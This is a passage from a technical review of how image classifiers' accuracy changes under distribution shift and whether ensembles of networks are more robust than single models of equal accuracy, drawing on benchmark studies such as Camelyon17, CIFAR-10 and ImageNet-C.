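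The theorem requires noise of equal size in every direction. If some directions are noisier than others, the linear relationship can fail even under a shift as simple as added random noise. Consider two classifiers that each rely on a single feature. The first feature has class means of $\pm2$ and a standard deviation of 1, and the second has class means of $\pm0.2$ and a standard deviation of 0.1. Both classifiers are 97.7% accurate. Adding noise of variance 1 to both features lowers the first classifier to 92.1% and the second to 57.9%, because the noise is much larger than the second feature's class means. If the noise added to each feature instead has the same variance as that feature, both classifiers drop to 92.1% and the linear relationship holds.

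Photographs have unequal variance of this kind, and the linear relationship was weak for them, as the example suggests. Miller and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models on images with equal Gaussian noise in every direction, and the linear fit between accuracy on the original and noisy images had an $R^2$ of 0.44. When the Gaussian noise had the same covariance as the CIFAR-10 images, $R^2$ rose to 0.93. This supports the theory for one corruption but does not explain every exception. For example, each corruption gave a more linear relationship on ImageNet-C than on CIFAR10-C, and the researchers left the reason open.

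The theorem also assumes that training gives the model no information about the direction of the shift. An attacker who knows the models can choose a direction that hurts particular ones, and the relation between the two accuracies can then be far from linear. Pretraining on other data can instead give a model information that helps it under the shift. Networks pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned fell on the same line as networks trained from scratch for CIFAR10.2 and the satellite images, but on a different line for the wildlife cameras. Miller and colleagues conjecture that ImageNet photographs show objects from more varied viewpoints than camera traps do, which would help with a new camera but not with satellite images, which are all taken from above.

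The amount of fine-tuning also matters. The researchers applied ImageNet networks to CIFAR-10 with no further training and found that their results fell on a separate line, closer to equal accuracy on both test sets. Andreassen and colleagues found that pretrained models lie above the usual line early in fine-tuning but fall on it by the end. An ensemble of fine-tuned networks should therefore be compared with single networks that had the same pretraining and a similar amount of fine-tuning. Otherwise, its effective robustness may come from the pretraining rather than the averaging.

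### When one in-distribution score fits many outcomes

The largest exception Miller and colleagues found is Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from breast cancer patients at several hospitals. The task is to decide whether a small patch of tissue contains tumour. The shifted test set comes from a hospital that supplied no training images and that stains and images tissue differently. Since there are two classes, guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

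Models with 95% in-distribution accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% to 95% at the new hospital. The spread remained when the researchers averaged each model's accuracy over ten training runs, so random seeds alone did not explain it. Pretraining on ImageNet did not reduce the spread. Strong data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images, reduced it but did not eliminate it. In-distribution accuracy would have given a hospital almost no help in choosing between these models.

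One possible cause of the spread in shifted accuracy on Camelyon17 is that patches from the same slide or hospital resemble one another, so a large test set contains fewer independent examples than its size suggests. Miller and colleagues tested this idea on CIFAR-10 by making several altered copies of a small set of images. Reducing the effective size of the test set in this way increased the variation in shifted accuracy much more than reducing the effective size of the training set. The experiment shows that similar images can cause such a spread, but not that they did in Camelyon17.

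### Better before the shift, worse after it

A negative relation between in-distribution and shifted accuracy would be more troubling than a weak one. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) looked for cases where higher in-distribution accuracy goes with lower shifted accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues had reported no such cases in a large study that fine-tuned ImageNet networks on many datasets. Shifted accuracy rose linearly with in-distribution accuracy on only some of those datasets. On others, models with nearly equal in-distribution accuracy differed widely on shifted data, all models did poorly on it, or there was no clear pattern.

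Teney and colleagues returned to Camelyon17 with ten DenseNet-121 networks that the makers of the dataset had trained from different random starts. They retrained only the last layer of each network, using ten random seeds and between one and ten epochs (passes through the training data), which gave 1,000 models. They also trained 24 copies of the last layer together, with a penalty that pushed the copies to rely on different features.

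Among the ordinary models built on the same network, those with higher in-distribution accuracy tended to have lower accuracy on shifted data. Most of this pattern came from the number of training epochs, and the seeds had little effect. The in-distribution accuracies were so close that the researchers had to enlarge some plots to see the pattern. The models trained with the penalty covered a much wider range of in-distribution accuracy, and their shifted accuracy clearly rose with in-distribution accuracy up to a peak and then fell.

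They also showed how an experiment can miss this. When they kept only the ordinary models trained for ten epochs and put all ten networks on one plot, the falling lines disappeared. The remaining models formed a vertical band, with similar in-distribution accuracy and widely different shifted accuracy. Wenzel and colleagues had reported the same pattern for some datasets.

Teney and colleagues trained standard networks on five datasets besides Camelyon17 and found inverse correlations between in-distribution and shifted accuracy, to different extents, on four. On Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background is a shortcut, the epoch with the best in-distribution accuracy often did not have the best shifted accuracy. A developer who stopped training at that epoch would often miss models that do better on shifted data.

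Errors in the training labels can also reverse the trend. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) uses a version of the MNIST handwritten digits in which each digit's colour is correlated with its label. The shifted test set has correct labels and a weaker correlation between colour and label. Among networks that fitted every training label, including the wrong ones, those with higher accuracy on the usual test set tended to have lower accuracy on the shifted one. The two accuracies rose together when the training labels were correct, or when training stopped before the networks had fitted the wrong labels.

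These results show that inverse correlations occur on real data, but not that they are common among the models people would deploy. The clearest evidence on Camelyon17 comes from models trained to differ from one another, some of which had in-distribution accuracy too low for any developer to accept. Miller and colleagues had already listed Camelyon17 as an exception to the usual positive correlation. On the datasets where they varied the length of training, models moved along the line on which shifted accuracy rises with in-distribution accuracy.

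But the unusual models are relevant to ensembles. One way to build an ensemble is to penalize members for relying on the same features. A developer who then keeps only the members with the highest in-distribution accuracy may discard the ones that would do best after the shift.

### Shifts that never punish a shortcut

Shortcuts help a model before the shift, so the most accurate models could suffer most when the shortcuts fail. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues, 2025) argues that this rarely shows up because most domain generalization benchmarks contain no shift that makes shortcuts harmful. Domain generalization is the study of models that must work on data from sources absent from training. The paper derives necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on shortcuts, and shows that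 the rising trend between accuracy before and after the shift disappears when these conditions hold. According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a shift exposes this reliance only if the shortcut reverses its meaning or carries a much weaker signal afterwards.

An invented example shows why "much weaker" matters. Suppose a classifier must tell two animals apart by their shape and the background of the photograph. Shape gives a signal of $\pm1$ with noise of variance 1, before and after the shift. The background has the same noise, and before the shift it has the same signal. The table compares three linear classifiers, which give the background no weight, half the weight of shape, or the same weight as shape.

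| Weight on background | Before the shift (signal 1) | Slightly weaker background (0.8) | Much weaker background (0.2) | Reversed background (−0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% | 84.1% |
| Half | 91.0% | 89.5% | 83.7% | 74.9% |
| Equal | 92.1% | 89.8% | 80.2% | 63.8% |

When the background signal drops only from 1 to 0.8, the classifier that relies on it most is still the best, and accuracy on the shifted data rises with accuracy on the usual test set. A researcher with only that shifted test set could conclude that the more accurate classifier is also more robust. When the signal drops to 0.2 or reverses, the order of the classifiers flips. The three classifiers are the same in every column, so the trend depends on the shift as well as on the models.

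Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues checked leading benchmark datasets from two collections, WILDS and DomainBed, and found that most still show the rising trend, according to Stanford HAI's article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025). They therefore consider those datasets unsuitable for testing whether a method avoids shortcuts. The article describes a model that learned to recognise a collapsed lung from X-rays, many of which showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube can miss untreated patients.

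The argument offers a different interpretation of the linear trend but doesn't refute it. In-distribution accuracy still predicts shifted accuracy on these benchmarks, which is all Miller and colleagues claimed for the shifts they tested. Whether a benchmark is misspecified also depends on what it is used to test. ImageNetV2 is a poor test of whether a model relies on backgrounds, but a reasonable test of how well it handles new photographs collected by the same procedure.

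A survey of benchmarks cannot show how often shifts in practice resemble those in the last two columns of the table, so a developer has to judge this from the application. New handwriting may contain few cues whose meaning reverses, while hospital images may contain many.

### What an average can hide

Accuracy on a shifted test set can rise with in-distribution accuracy overall, even when the set contains many images on which better models do worse. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built OODSelect to find such images, and describe it in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*. They train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data and record which shifted examples each model gets right. An optimiser then searches for a subset of a chosen size on which the models' accuracy correlates as negatively as possible with their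 in-distribution accuracy.

The search and the final test use different models, so the subset cannot merely fit the quirks of the models used to select it. The researchers count a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a reversed trend. The table gives the largest subsets they found.

| Shifted data | Examples | Largest subset with a reversed trend | Share | Models trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from another hospital system | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% | 1,800 |
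| Online comments about other demographic groups | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% | 710 |
| Camelyon17 tissue, hospital 5 | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% | 944 |
| VLCS, objects from another photo collection | 2,656 | 800 | 30% | 4,200 |
| Camelyon17 tissue, hospital 4 | 129,838 | 35,000 | 27% | 944 |
| Terra Incognita, wildlife at another location | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% | 2,980 |
| PACS, sketches of objects | 3,929 | 250 | 6% | 2,804 |

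On the chest X-rays, where models decide whether an image shows any abnormality, the correlation was 0.86 over the full shifted set and −0.60 on the 55,000 selected images. On the wildlife photographs, it was 0.89 overall and −0.77 on a subset of 1,000. The selected photographs tended to show animals that were partly hidden or caught by an infrared camera, while the excluded ones looked more like the training data. PACS was much less affected, since a subset of 60% already had a correlation of about zero.

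Several checks suggest that the subsets are more than a product of the search:

- Randomly chosen subsets kept the strong positive correlation, so reducing the test set does not reverse the trend.
- The examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero. The reversed trend therefore does not simply pick out hard or mislabelled images.
- When the search used one family of network designs and the test used another, the effect changed in strength but remained.
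- A rank correlation, which a few extreme models cannot distort, gave similar results.

Vision-language models, which learn from images and text, showed positive correlations of 0.62 to 1.00 on the selected subsets when the researchers applied them without further training. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues warn against interpreting this as robustness. The models were not trained specifically on either source, so both test sets may count as shifted for them, or both may have been in their original training data.

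The optimiser used the correct labels to search for subsets that contradict the linear trend, so the subsets it found may not resemble data that anyone will meet in use. The published abstract says the overall correlation "can be an artifact" of combining different kinds of examples, softened from "is often" in an earlier version. The selected X-rays do differ from the rest in medically meaningful ways, including the patients' sex and race and the presence of support devices. Most of the other datasets lack such information, and the researchers got inconsistent results when they had AI models describe the subsets.

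The overall trend also still holds for accuracy on the whole shifted set. Suppose one X-ray model has higher in-distribution accuracy than another, and is 1 point worse on the selected 77% of shifted images but 10 points better on the remaining 23%. It is then about 1.5 points better on the whole set. Correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy the models with higher in-distribution accuracy lose on the subset, so the correlation can be strongly negative even when the loss is small.

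A hospital should choose the model with higher in-distribution accuracy if its patients resemble the shifted set as a whole, but not if they resemble the selected images, where that model is less accurate. Similarly, an ensemble could gain accuracy on the shifted test set as a whole while losing accuracy on most of the images in it.

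## Is an ensemble more robust than a single model of equal accuracy?

Ensembles do not appear to be more robust than single models of equal accuracy on the standard shifted test sets for images. Abe and colleagues compared hundreds of ensembles with single networks and found that an ensemble does about as well after a shift as a single network with the same in-distribution accuracy. Results were mixed in a small experiment with a strong shortcut in the training data. An ensemble of eight networks beat a single network by 17 points after the shift in one setting, but a larger single network beat a two-member ensemble by 25 points in another.

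### Ensembles on the single networks' trend

Abe and colleagues took their single networks mainly from two existing collections. Miller and colleagues' collection had 137 CIFAR-10 networks, covering 32 designs with two to five random seeds each. Taori and colleagues' collection had 78 ImageNet networks, each of a different design. Abe and colleagues built their deep ensembles from five copies each of ten designs on CIFAR-10 and three designs on ImageNet. They left out one copy at a time to form five ensembles of four networks per design, and combined the networks' predictions by soft voting.

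The shifted test sets were CIFAR10.1, ImageNetV2, CINIC-10, and the corrupted sets CIFAR10-C and ImageNet-C. CINIC-10 has the same ten classes as CIFAR-10, but its images are downscaled ImageNet photographs that different people selected using different criteria. The researchers plotted shifted error against in-distribution error and fitted one straight line to the single networks and another to the ensembles. If ensembles had effective robustness, they would have lower shifted error than single networks with the same in-distribution error. The researchers used raw error rates, whereas Miller and colleagues used the probit scale.

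They repeated the comparison for cross-entropy, the Brier score and a calibration measure. The calibration measure groups predictions by confidence and takes the root mean square of the gaps between each group's average confidence and its accuracy. The table gives the fits for ImageNet and ImageNetV2, based on 93 single networks and 274 ensembles.

| Measure | $R^2$, single networks | $R^2$, ensembles | Coefficient, single networks | Coefficient, ensembles |
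|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.105 | 0.101 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.443 | 0.428 |
| Brier score | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.159 | 0.156 |
| Calibration | 0.090 | 0.113 | 0.067 | 0.058 |

The coefficients are presumably the lines' intercepts, since slopes this small would mean that shifted error barely changes with in-distribution error. For the first three measures, the two lines nearly coincide. The calibration results hardly form a line, because the ImageNet networks split into two groups, one well calibrated after the shift and one badly calibrated, depending on their design. The finding for calibration is only that ensembles were no better calibrated after the shift than single networks with similar calibration before it.

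The CIFAR-10 evidence is less precise. The coefficient for error is 0.029 for single networks, with a standard error of 0.006, and 0.039 for ensembles. If these are intercepts, they differ by one percentage point, which is as much as many ensembles gain over their members, so the fits could miss a small difference in robustness. The paper's appendix also gives identical numbers for CINIC-10 and CIFAR10.1, so one of the two tables is probably a copying mistake.

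Ensembles did somewhat better than comparable single networks on CIFAR10.1 by one measure, expected calibration error, which is more common and averages the absolute gaps rather than the squared ones. Abe and colleagues give this little weight because expected calibration error before a shift barely predicts its value after one, even among single networks, so there is no trend against which to measure effective robustness. The trend in accuracy also weakened on the most heavily corrupted ImageNet images, but ensembles and single networks still overlapped.

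Ensembles of mixed designs gave the same result. The researchers grouped their single networks by in-distribution accuracy and drew four at random from each group, so the members were about equally accurate but differed in design or training. They also tested implicit ensembles, which imitate several models inside one network. Monte Carlo dropout runs a network several times with different units switched off, and MIMO trains one network to handle several inputs at once and uses its separate outputs as members. The implicit ensembles also fell on the single networks' trend, although there were only 18 of them.

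The paper also mentions BatchEnsemble, in which the members share most of their weights, but its appendix counts only dropout and MIMO models. A later study, *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), suggests that this omission matters little. It compared BatchEnsemble with deep ensembles on CIFAR-10 and its corrupted version, and concluded that BatchEnsemble behaves more like one network than like several.

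### One wide network against four ordinary ones

Ensembles and single models could follow the same trend but get different images right, so Abe and colleagues also compared an ensemble with a larger network image by image. The ensemble combined four copies of ResNet-18, a standard 18-layer network, and the single network was WideResNet-18-4, a related design with wider layers. Both had a Brier score of 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR10.1. A second comparison used an ensemble of VGG-11 networks, an older design, and CINIC-10 as the shifted test set.

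| Models compared | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Shifted test set | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 ensemble | 94.26% | CIFAR10.1 | 86.10% |
| WideResNet-18-4 | 94.28% | CIFAR10.1 | 86.26% |
| VGG-11 ensemble | 93.44% | CINIC-10 | 67.88% |
| WideResNet-18-4 | 94.32% | CINIC-10 | 68.84% |

The first pair is the closest the paper comes to a direct test of question (c). The two models are 0.02 points apart before the shift and 0.16 points apart after it, which is no larger than the variation between training runs of the wide network. The second pair is less well matched, since the ensemble is about 0.9 points behind on CIFAR-10. It is also about a point behind on CINIC-10.

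For each image, the researchers then calculated how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on the Brier score of one ResNet-18. The improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR10.1. If ensembles corrected mistakes that a single network cannot, the improvements should come from different images, especially after a shift.

Some of this correlation is built in, because both improvements are measured from the same ResNet-18, and any better model has more room to improve on images where that network does badly. The comparison therefore depends on the controls, in which the researchers compared two ensembles or two single networks of similar accuracy. They found no statistically significant difference between the controls and the original pairs. The improvements may still differ, but any effect specific to ensembles was too small for the test to detect.

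Abe and colleagues limit their conclusion to ensembles of neural networks, and they expect it to depend on the networks being large enough to fit all their training examples. They leave open whether it holds for random forests or other ensembles of weak models. They also compare models of equal accuracy, not equal compute, and note that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward. They still recommend ensembling as a reliable way to improve a network's performance before and after a shift.

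The test sets also limit the evidence, because none of the five was designed to make a shortcut learned from the training data misleading. If Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues are right that most benchmarks lack such shifts, ensembles could match single networks on all five and still differ from them where shortcuts fail.

### Why averaging keeps a model on the line

In the Gaussian setting of Miller and colleagues, the result follows from their theorem. Each member is a linear classifier with weights $\theta_i$ of length 1, and its score for an input $x$ is $\theta_i^\top x$. Averaging the scores of $M$ members gives

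$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\theta_i^\top x=\bar\theta^\top x,\qquad \bar\theta=\frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\theta_i$$

The ensemble is thus another linear classifier, with weights $\bar\theta$. Rescaling the weights does not change the sign of any score, so the theorem covers the ensemble just as it covers a single model, as long as training gave no member information about the direction of the shift.

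The ensemble can still be more accurate than its members. The average of several unit vectors that point in different directions is shorter than 1. If every two members' weights have dot product $c$, its length is

$$\|\bar\theta\|=\sqrt{c+\frac{1-c}{M}}$$

When the members are equally accurate, the ensemble's accuracy on the probit scale is theirs divided by this length, both in distribution and under shift. Under shift, this holds apart from the small term in the theorem that depends on the random direction of the shift. Ensembling therefore moves the model up the line.

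For example, if four members have $c=0.5$ and 90% in-distribution accuracy, the length is 0.79 and the ensemble's in-distribution accuracy is 94.7%. A shift whose line has a slope of 0.7 lowers the members to 81.5% and the ensemble to 87.2%. The ensemble's lead over its members grows from 4.7 to 5.7 points, but a single linear classifier with 94.7% in-distribution accuracy would also be expected to score 87.2% after the shift.

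The argument is slightly less exact for deep ensembles, which average probabilities rather than scores. With two classes and two members, averaging probabilities always chooses the same class as averaging scores. With three members, the choices can differ. For example, scores of 4, −1.5 and −1.5 have a positive average, but the corresponding probabilities of 0.98, 0.18 and 0.18 average 0.45, which favours the other class.

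The argument also needs the noise to be equal in every direction, as the line itself does. In the earlier example, two classifiers each rely on one feature, and the second feature has a tenth of the first's signal and noise. Multiplying the second score by ten puts both on the same scale, and averaging them then gives 99.8% accuracy, compared with 97.7% for each alone. The added noise that lowered the members' average accuracy to 75.0% lowers the ensemble's to 65.3%. The ensemble was about 2 points more accurate than its average member before this shift and almost 10 points less accurate after it, because averaging let the ruined feature damage every prediction.

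*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2024) reaches a similar conclusion for random-feature models, which are somewhat closer to real networks than linear classifiers of pixels are. A random-feature model turns each input into many numbers, called features, through a layer whose weights stay at their random starting values, and training sets only the last layer. The models in the main theorem predict a numerical value and have more features than training examples, so they fit every training label exactly.

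The theorem concerns the average of infinitely many such models, each with its own random draw of the same limited number of features. Under mild conditions, this average makes exactly the same prediction for every input as one model with infinitely many features. The two therefore have the same error on every test set, shifted or not.

For models of realistic size, the comparison is between $M$ models with $D$ features each and one model with $MD$ features. Both have the same average prediction over random draws of the features, so any difference in expected squared error must come from their variance. Averaging $M$ independent models divides the variance by $M$. Giving one model $M$ times as many features does roughly the same, because its variance is approximately proportional to one over the number of features:

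$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{M}V_D(x)}_{\text{ensemble}}\;\approx\;\underbrace{V_{MD}(x)}_{\text{one larger model}}$$

Here $V_D(x)$ is the variance of the prediction for input $x$ with $D$ features. Because the relation holds for each input, a change in the mix of inputs does not favour the ensemble.

The theory is also a possible explanation for the correlated improvements that Abe and colleagues found. In this model, the variance among members at a given input equals the expected squared difference between one member and the infinitely wide model. Members therefore disagree most on the inputs where extra width would change the prediction most.

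The equivalence weakens as training penalises large weights more strongly, although for small penalties the difference is at most proportional to the penalty. It fails for models with fewer features than training examples, where averaging itself acts like a penalty. This failure supports Abe and colleagues' expectation that older kinds of ensemble may behave differently. Dern and colleagues also trained real networks on 12,000 examples of Californian house prices and found that ensembles and single networks with the same total number of parameters had similar errors.

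For question (c), the most important thing random-feature theory leaves out is feature learning. A random-feature model cannot learn features for an object's shape rather than its background, because its features are fixed before training. Two real networks may differ in which they learn, so the theory cannot be used to predict whether averaging them would help when the background stops being informative.

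### Do separately trained networks know different things?

Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, found that separately trained networks learn different features, and that this difference matters more on new datasets than on the training dataset. They trained several copies of ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, on ImageNet with different random seeds and combined the outputs of their second-to-last layers into one set of features. They then trained a new linear classifier on these features for each of three other image collections, and did the same with single wide networks.

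| Source of the features | Parameters (millions) | ImageNet | iNaturalist 2018 | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet-50s, trained separately | 47 | 77.6% | 43.3% | 76.1% | 91.9% |
| One ResNet-50, twice as wide | 94 | 77.6% | 37.3% | 72.7% | 90.9% |
| Ten ResNet-50s, trained separately | 235 | 78.4% | 49.7% | 79.6% | 93.8% |
| One ResNet-50, four times as wide | 375 | 78.5% | 38.7% | 74.8% | 92.1% |

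The two rows in each pair have almost the same accuracy on ImageNet, but the joined networks have fewer parameters and do better on all three new collections, by up to 11 points. Separate training matters as well as size. Four ResNet-50s joined and then trained as one network reached 41.9% on iNaturalist, compared with 46.6% for four trained separately.

Their explanation is that nothing in training preserves a feature that duplicates information the network already uses, even if the feature would be useful elsewhere. Different runs keep different features, and joining the runs recovers some of what each one dropped. Their test with a single network supports part of this. A ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, scored 94.9% on CIFAR-10, and its features gave 29.2% on CIFAR-100. Without weight decay, it scored 91.4% on CIFAR-10, but its features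 gave 49.7% on CIFAR-100.

This is compatible with the finding that deep ensembles fall on the same trend as single networks, because the two experiments use the networks differently. Zhang and Bottou trained a new classifier on labelled examples from each new collection, so it could give more weight to the features that were useful there. Soft voting weights every member equally and uses no new labels. The new collections also have different classes, so they test how well features transfer to another task, while a shifted test set keeps the task the same. The members seem to contain the extra information, but simple averaging may not be able to use it.

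Researchers still disagree about how the two results fit together. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) contrasts Zhang and Bottou's result, and a 2025 extension of it by Yang and colleagues, with Abe and colleagues' argument. On Abe and colleagues' side, it also cites Mandal and colleagues, who found in 2026 that training each member better helps more than adding members. It calls the general problem of getting members to differ usefully "still quite open".

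Tests on data from real applications have mostly addressed whether ensembles beat single models at all. *Beyond Deep Ensembles* (2023) found that on shifted data, ensembles of convolutional networks were much more accurate and much better calibrated than methods that estimate uncertainty from variations on one trained network. It found no benefit from ensembling large pretrained transformers that were then fine-tuned. Neither finding compares models of equal in-distribution accuracy.

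The most direct recent challenge comes from *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026), which compared how well ensembles and single models with the same total number of parameters or the same training compute predict the next piece of text. The ensemble's gain over its average member shrank as the models grew, but more slowly than the error the members shared. Ensembles should therefore become more competitive with size, which the researchers write goes "in spirit" against Abe and colleagues.

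At the sizes the researchers tested, most ensembles did worse than the larger single model on ordinary web text. One pair of models with 371 million parameters each beat a single model of 759 million that had seen the same amount of text. The pair only tied with a model of 598 million that took the same compute to train but had seen more text. For that family of models, the researchers project that pairs will overtake single models of equal training compute at between 20 billion and 750 billion parameters per member. The range is wide because they are uncertain how much of the error no model could remove.

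On specialised text, such as music notation, chemical formulas, chess games and computer-checkable proofs, disagreement among the members could be several times higher than on ordinary text, and many ensembles beat single models of equal budget. An ensemble that loses on ordinary text but wins on unusual text would be a sign of effective robustness. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues did not test for this, because they matched models by budget rather than by performance on ordinary text. Their claim is also about performance at a given budget, while Abe and colleagues claim only that a suitable larger model can match an ensemble, whatever budget it needs, so both claims can be true.

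### Digits on misleading backgrounds

The standard test sets lack a strong shortcut, but a controlled experiment can include one. In *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, Hidayat (2026) pasted handwritten MNIST digits as black silhouettes onto CIFAR-10 photographs. Each digit had $N$ backgrounds that no other digit shared, so a network could learn to classify the training images either by recognising the digit or by memorising which photographs go with which label. Memorising becomes harder as $N$ increases.

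Hidayat used two shifted test sets. The first reused the training photographs as backgrounds but shuffled which digit each set of photographs went with, so the shortcut gave wrong answers. The second used background photographs the networks had never seen, so the shortcut gave no useful answer. The main experiments used LeNet, a small convolutional network with about 62,000 parameters, and averaged 20 runs for each setting.

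| Backgrounds per digit | Shifted test set | One network | Eight networks, averaged | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Shuffled backgrounds | 37.5% | 42.1% | 4.6 |
| 4 | New backgrounds | 45.7% | 67.6% | 21.9 |
| 8 | Shuffled backgrounds | 71.3% | 88.4% | 17.1 |

In-distribution accuracy stayed high throughout, so it did not reveal these differences. Averaging added little with 32 or more backgrounds per digit, where a single network already scored above 91% on the shuffled set. It did not help with very few backgrounds, where nearly every prediction followed the background. The gain from averaging was largest in between, and at eight backgrounds its 95% confidence interval was 8.4 to 26.8 points.

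Shared error explains this pattern. A LeNet given only the digits, without backgrounds, reached about 94%, so the digits alone carried enough information. When all the members rely on the background, averaging cannot help. With eight backgrounds per digit, the members rely on it to different degrees or on different images, and the ones that recognise the digit can outvote the others. Hidayat also found that accuracy at such intermediate settings depended most on which members he included.

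To check that the gain came from relying less on the background, he counted how often a prediction matched the digit that the background had accompanied in training. With eight backgrounds per digit, 26.9% of one network's predictions on the shuffled images matched, compared with 16.3% of the ensemble's. Some of the ensemble's matches were correct predictions, since it was right on 88.4% of the images and the two figures add up to more than 100%. Some shuffled backgrounds must therefore still have matched the correct digit. Each member had the same training as the single network, so the drop must come mainly from averaging and not from members that had learned to ignore the background.

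The result depends heavily on the loss function. The main experiments trained the networks to minimise squared error, and at eight backgrounds per digit the ensemble of eight was 17 points more accurate than a single network on the shuffled images. With cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers, accuracy was 33.1 points lower for the single network and 51.1 points lower for the ensemble, which left both at about 38%. The largest ensemble gain with cross-entropy was 5.3 points, at 16 backgrounds per digit.

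Hidayat then compared an ensemble with a single network of similar size. Two copies of WRN-16-1, a small wide residual network, together have 349,000 parameters, and one WRN-28-1, a deeper version, has 369,000. On the shuffled images at 16 backgrounds per digit, the deeper network was 25.4 points more accurate (confidence interval 7.4 to 42.5). Averaging the two smaller networks improved accuracy by at most 2.5 points over one of them, and that gain could be zero.

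This comparison is less reliable than the one with LeNet. Some of these networks failed to learn even the ordinary task, and Hidayat excluded results with in-distribution accuracy below 90%. At 16 backgrounds, that removed 6 of the 20 results for the smaller network and 1 of the 10 for the larger, so the remaining runs may not be typical of the design. The ensemble also had only two members.

Averaging LeNets raised shifted accuracy a great deal, but this is hard to call effective robustness because that requires a trend among single models, and here there was almost none. All the models had high in-distribution accuracy, yet with eight backgrounds per digit, a single LeNet scored 71.3% on the shuffled images, a WRN-28-1 scored 26.6% and a WRN-16-1 scored 13.0%. Choosing a different single network changed shifted accuracy by more than averaging eight copies did, much as the choice of network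 did on the Camelyon17 tissue images.

This artificial test shows that averaging can weaken a shortcut when the members depend on it unequally, and that ensembles and single networks with equal in-distribution accuracy can still differ greatly. It cannot show how often this happens with real images. In Hidayat's data the background predicted the label perfectly, while most real shortcuts are only partly reliable. His networks were also tiny by current standards, and some of the larger ones he tried relied on the background even where LeNet mostly did not. A more realistic test would need photographs with a known shortcut that can be broken, such as those in Waterbirds, and a range of single networks to compare with the ensembles.

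## Do ensembles keep their advantage when image quality or the camera changes?

Ensembles of separately trained networks usually stay more accurate than their members when the images get worse or come from a new device. In three studies that measured the gain in points before and after a change in the images, the gain afterwards was 1 to about 1.5 times as large. But the lead is small. An ensemble of four networks made 19% fewer errors than a single network on clean photographs, but only 4% fewer on badly corrupted ones. Ensembles made from one network, for example by switching off different units on each run, were much less predictable, and one that helped before the change did harm after it.

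### How corruption benchmarks are made

A corruption benchmark is an ordinary test set whose images a program has damaged. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Dietterich published the best-known ones, CIFAR10-C and ImageNet-C, in 2019. Their programs add noise like that of a camera sensor in poor light, blur the image as a moving camera would, simulate weather such as snow or fog, or compress the file until it loses detail. Each effect has five levels of severity. MNIST-C, by Norman Mu and Justin Gilmer, applies similar damage to handwritten digits.

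The networks usually train on clean images, and each damaged image keeps the label of the original. Every severity uses the same photographs, so a fall in accuracy must come from the damage, not from a harder set of photographs.

Benchmark designers choose how large the severity steps are. In *ST-LoRA*, a study of crop images, Farag, Hoxha and colleagues (2026) cut the brightness of their test images to 60%, 40%, 25%, 10% and 5% of the original, and an image at 5% is almost black. They chose these levels to fall outside the training range, where brightness never dropped below 70%. Results "at severity 5" therefore describe an extreme condition and do not show how often a camera in use would produce it.

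### Ten networks and eighty kinds of damage

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran an early large comparison of ensembles with rival methods on these sets. They trained 20-layer networks on CIFAR-10 and 50-layer networks on ImageNet, then tested them on 16 kinds of damage at five severities, which makes 80 damaged versions of each test set. They compared seven methods:

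- one ordinary network;
- the same network with temperature scaling, which divides its logits by a single number fitted on validation data;
- Monte Carlo dropout;
- a deep ensemble of ten networks;
- stochastic variational inference, which learns a probability distribution for each weight instead of a single value;
- two cheaper methods that apply dropout or variational inference only near the last layer.

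Every method lost accuracy as the damage grew, and the ensemble had the highest accuracy under shift on both datasets. Ovadia and colleagues plotted accuracy by severity but tabulated other measures, so the clearest numbers are for the Brier score and expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy). The table gives quartiles of both measures over the damaged versions, from milder cases on the left to harder ones on the right. Lower is better.

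| Data and measure | Method | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Brier score | One network | 0.243 | 0.425 | 0.747 |
| | With temperature scaling | 0.227 | 0.392 | 0.670 |
| | Ensemble of ten | 0.165 | 0.299 | 0.572 |
| CIFAR-10, calibration error | One network | 0.057 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| | With temperature scaling | 0.022 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| | Ensemble of ten | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
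| ImageNet, Brier score | One network | 0.553 | 0.733 | 0.914 |
| | With temperature scaling | 0.551 | 0.726 | 0.899 |
| | Ensemble of ten | 0.503 | 0.667 | 0.835 |
| ImageNet, calibration error | One network | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
| | With temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| | Ensemble of ten | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

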